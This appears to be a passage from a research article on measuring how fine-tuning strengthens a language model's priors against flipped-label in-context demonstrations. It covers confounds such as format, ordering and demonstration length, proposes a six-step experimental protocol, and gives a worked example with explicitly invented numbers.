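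Balanced labels make it harder to mistake copying for learning, provided the experimenter scores each class separately. A model that has learned flipped labels will call good reviews "negative" and bad reviews "positive", while one that just repeats "negative" will match the flipped labels only on the good reviews.

Some of the early rise in a curve may come from the model learning which labels are allowed. Bertsch and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to sort requests into 151 types. At least part of the improvement came from the models giving fewer invalid labels, and invalid labels kept declining after accuracy had levelled off. To keep this effect out of the crossover count, an experimenter can compare the probabilities of the ordinary and flipped labels directly and report the total probability of all other outputs separately.

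### Correct demonstrations that hurt

Some demonstrations provide more evidence than others. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) added demonstrations one at a time in many random orders. A prompt with one demonstration could do much better or much worse than a prompt with none, depending on which demonstration it was. Most of the average gain came within the first eight demonstrations.

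A large set of correct demonstrations can also mislead a model. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 labelled film reviews. They reversed the sentiment of some reviews, usually by adding a negation, and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say … that this film is wonderful", and its label changed from positive to negative.

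| Model | All original reviews | All edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 66.0% |

Every label was correct in both conditions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversals as part of the rule and applied them to ordinary reviews. If so, correct demonstrations can produce some of the same wrong answers as flipped labels, and a demonstration set with many negations could change a flipped-label curve for reasons unrelated to the prior.

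The effect was much weaker in newer and larger models. The biggest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in the study were almost unaffected, so it may be a minor problem for tests of current frontier models. It matters more for models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, where most of the flipped-label evidence comes from.

Using the same demonstrations for every checkpoint prevents one checkpoint from getting an easier set than another. A shared set could still favor one checkpoint, because fine-tuning might make a model more sensitive to a misleading example. The experimenter also needs to test many different sets, so that one unusual set doesn't determine the result.

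### Format, order and length in tokens

Small changes of wording can switch a trained habit on or off. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejects simple sums. It answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". If the prompt with demonstrations phrased the question differently from the zero-shot prompt, the new wording could remove the habit, and researchers could wrongly attribute the change to the demonstrations.

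Chat formatting can have a similar effect. Without a chat template, two instruction-tuned models in Liu's study lost between 52 and 87 points when all the labels were the same. With the template, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the reverse pattern. This complicates comparisons with a base model, which has no chat template. The fairest approach is probably to test both models with the same plain layout, then retest the tuned model with its template.

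The order of the demonstrations matters most in short prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. A low crossover count may therefore depend heavily on order. Order can also matter in long prompts. Grouping 1,169 demonstrations of the 151 request types by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

The last demonstrations can have much more influence than the others. In one of Liu's tests, seven demonstrations had the same misleading label and one had the correct label. Accuracy was 100% when the correct one came last and zero when it came first. Order doesn't always have this effect. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 28 of their 32 reviews with edited ones, Llama-2-7B did worst when the edited reviews came last, but Llama-3.1-8B did worst when they came first.

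Demonstrations vary in length. In the datasets that Bertsch and colleagues used, they averaged 21 to 27 tokens for classification and 168 for summarising conversations, so 100 demonstrations could mean about 2,100 tokens or 16,800. Longer demonstrations may also carry more information, so neither the number of demonstrations nor the number of tokens allows a fair comparison of priors across tasks.

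### A protocol for separating the causes

The following experiment would control for most of these problems. It combines methods that researchers have already used separately.

1. **Create the checkpoints.** Start with one base model, fine-tune it towards a chosen set of answers, and save copies after increasing amounts of training. Include the original model. The amount of training is not itself a measure of the prior. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 after each of its three stages of fine-tuning and found that unintended habits sometimes grew and sometimes shrank from one stage to the next.
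2. **Fix the demonstrations.** Give every checkpoint the same balanced sets, in the same random orders. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* drew ten sets for each prompt length in advance and used them for every test question. It is better still to make each longer prompt by extending a shorter one, so that the curve doesn't jump because the examples changed. Uzunoglu and colleagues used a fixed set of 128 demonstrations in this way to check that differences between checkpoints came from training.
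3. **Change only the labels.** Run natural, flipped and arbitrary labels with the same reviews, and use the arbitrary-label curve to estimate the learning rate. The natural-label curve shows whether the model can still benefit from examples that agree with its prior.
4. **Add a neutral-context control.** Replace the demonstrations with ordinary text of the same length, divided into the same number of items, and ask the same questions. Qiu and colleagues used sentences such as "The sun rises in the east" in place of some reviews, which lowered accuracy only mildly. Unrelated conversations, as in the Tülu 3 experiment, are a better match for a chat model.
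5. **Measure probabilities at many lengths.** Continue until the curves flatten or the prompt is full. Record the probabilities of both labels and of everything else, with separate results for each class.
6. **Report four results.** These are the starting log odds, the rate at which demonstrations change them, the ceiling, and the crossover count. If there is no crossover, report the longest prompt tested as a lower bound.

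If the learning rates for arbitrary and flipped labels already differ before fine-tuning, the useful comparison is how much each of them changes afterwards.

### Two checkpoints with the same count

As an example with invented numbers, if the log odds of the flipped label start at −2 in the base model and grow by *γ* times the square root of the number of demonstrations, with a *γ* of 1, they reach zero after 4 demonstrations.

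Fine-tuning produces two checkpoints. Checkpoint A starts at −8 and still has a *γ* of 1. Checkpoint B still starts at −2, but its *γ* has fallen to 0.25. Both cross zero at 64 demonstrations, because 8 / 1 and 2 / 0.25 both equal 8, and 8 squared is 64. The table shows the probability of the demonstrated answer, assuming that *γ* is the same for arbitrary labels and that neither arbitrary pairing is more probable at the start.

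| Demonstrations | 0 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, flipped labels | 12% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Checkpoint A, flipped labels | 0.03% | 2% | 50% | over 99% |
| Checkpoint B, flipped labels | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| Base model, arbitrary labels | 50% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Checkpoint A, arbitrary labels | 50% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Checkpoint B, arbitrary labels | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

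The crossover count rose from 4 to 64 for both checkpoints, but only checkpoint A has a stronger prior. It learns arbitrary labels as fast as the base model. Checkpoint B has the same prior as the base model but has become worse at learning from examples of any kind.

With 16 flipped demonstrations, checkpoint A almost never gives the flipped answer, while checkpoint B gives it about a quarter of the time. With 256, checkpoint A almost always gives the flipped answer, while checkpoint B still gives the ordinary one about one time in eight. A developer worried about short prompts would therefore prefer A, and one worried about very long prompts would prefer B, although both checkpoints have the same crossover count.

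The neutral-context control could change how we interpret the result for checkpoint A. Suppose that irrelevant text as long as 64 demonstrations moves its log odds from −8 to −5. The demonstrations would then have contributed only 5 of the 8 units needed to reach the crossover, and the other 3 would have come from the prompt's length. Without the control, an experimenter would overestimate how much the model had learned from the labels.

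### What published studies have covered

No published study appears to have run this whole protocol on a fine-tuned language model. Arora and colleagues came closest to the training part, but they varied the amount of fine-tuning only in small artificial models and used neither flipped labels nor a neutral-context control. Kossen and colleagues came closest to the label part, with curves for all three kinds of label, but they didn't test a series of checkpoints. Bigelow and colleagues predicted crossover counts, but they changed the prior by steering instead of fine-tuning.

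Tülu 3 would be a practical place to start. Ai2 has released its full training data and checkpoints from three stages of fine-tuning, at sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Murray and colleagues have identified some of its trained habits and the data behind them, and have shown that the number of training examples affects the strength of one of those habits. A researcher could therefore vary the fine-tuning directly and see whether the crossover count changes with it.
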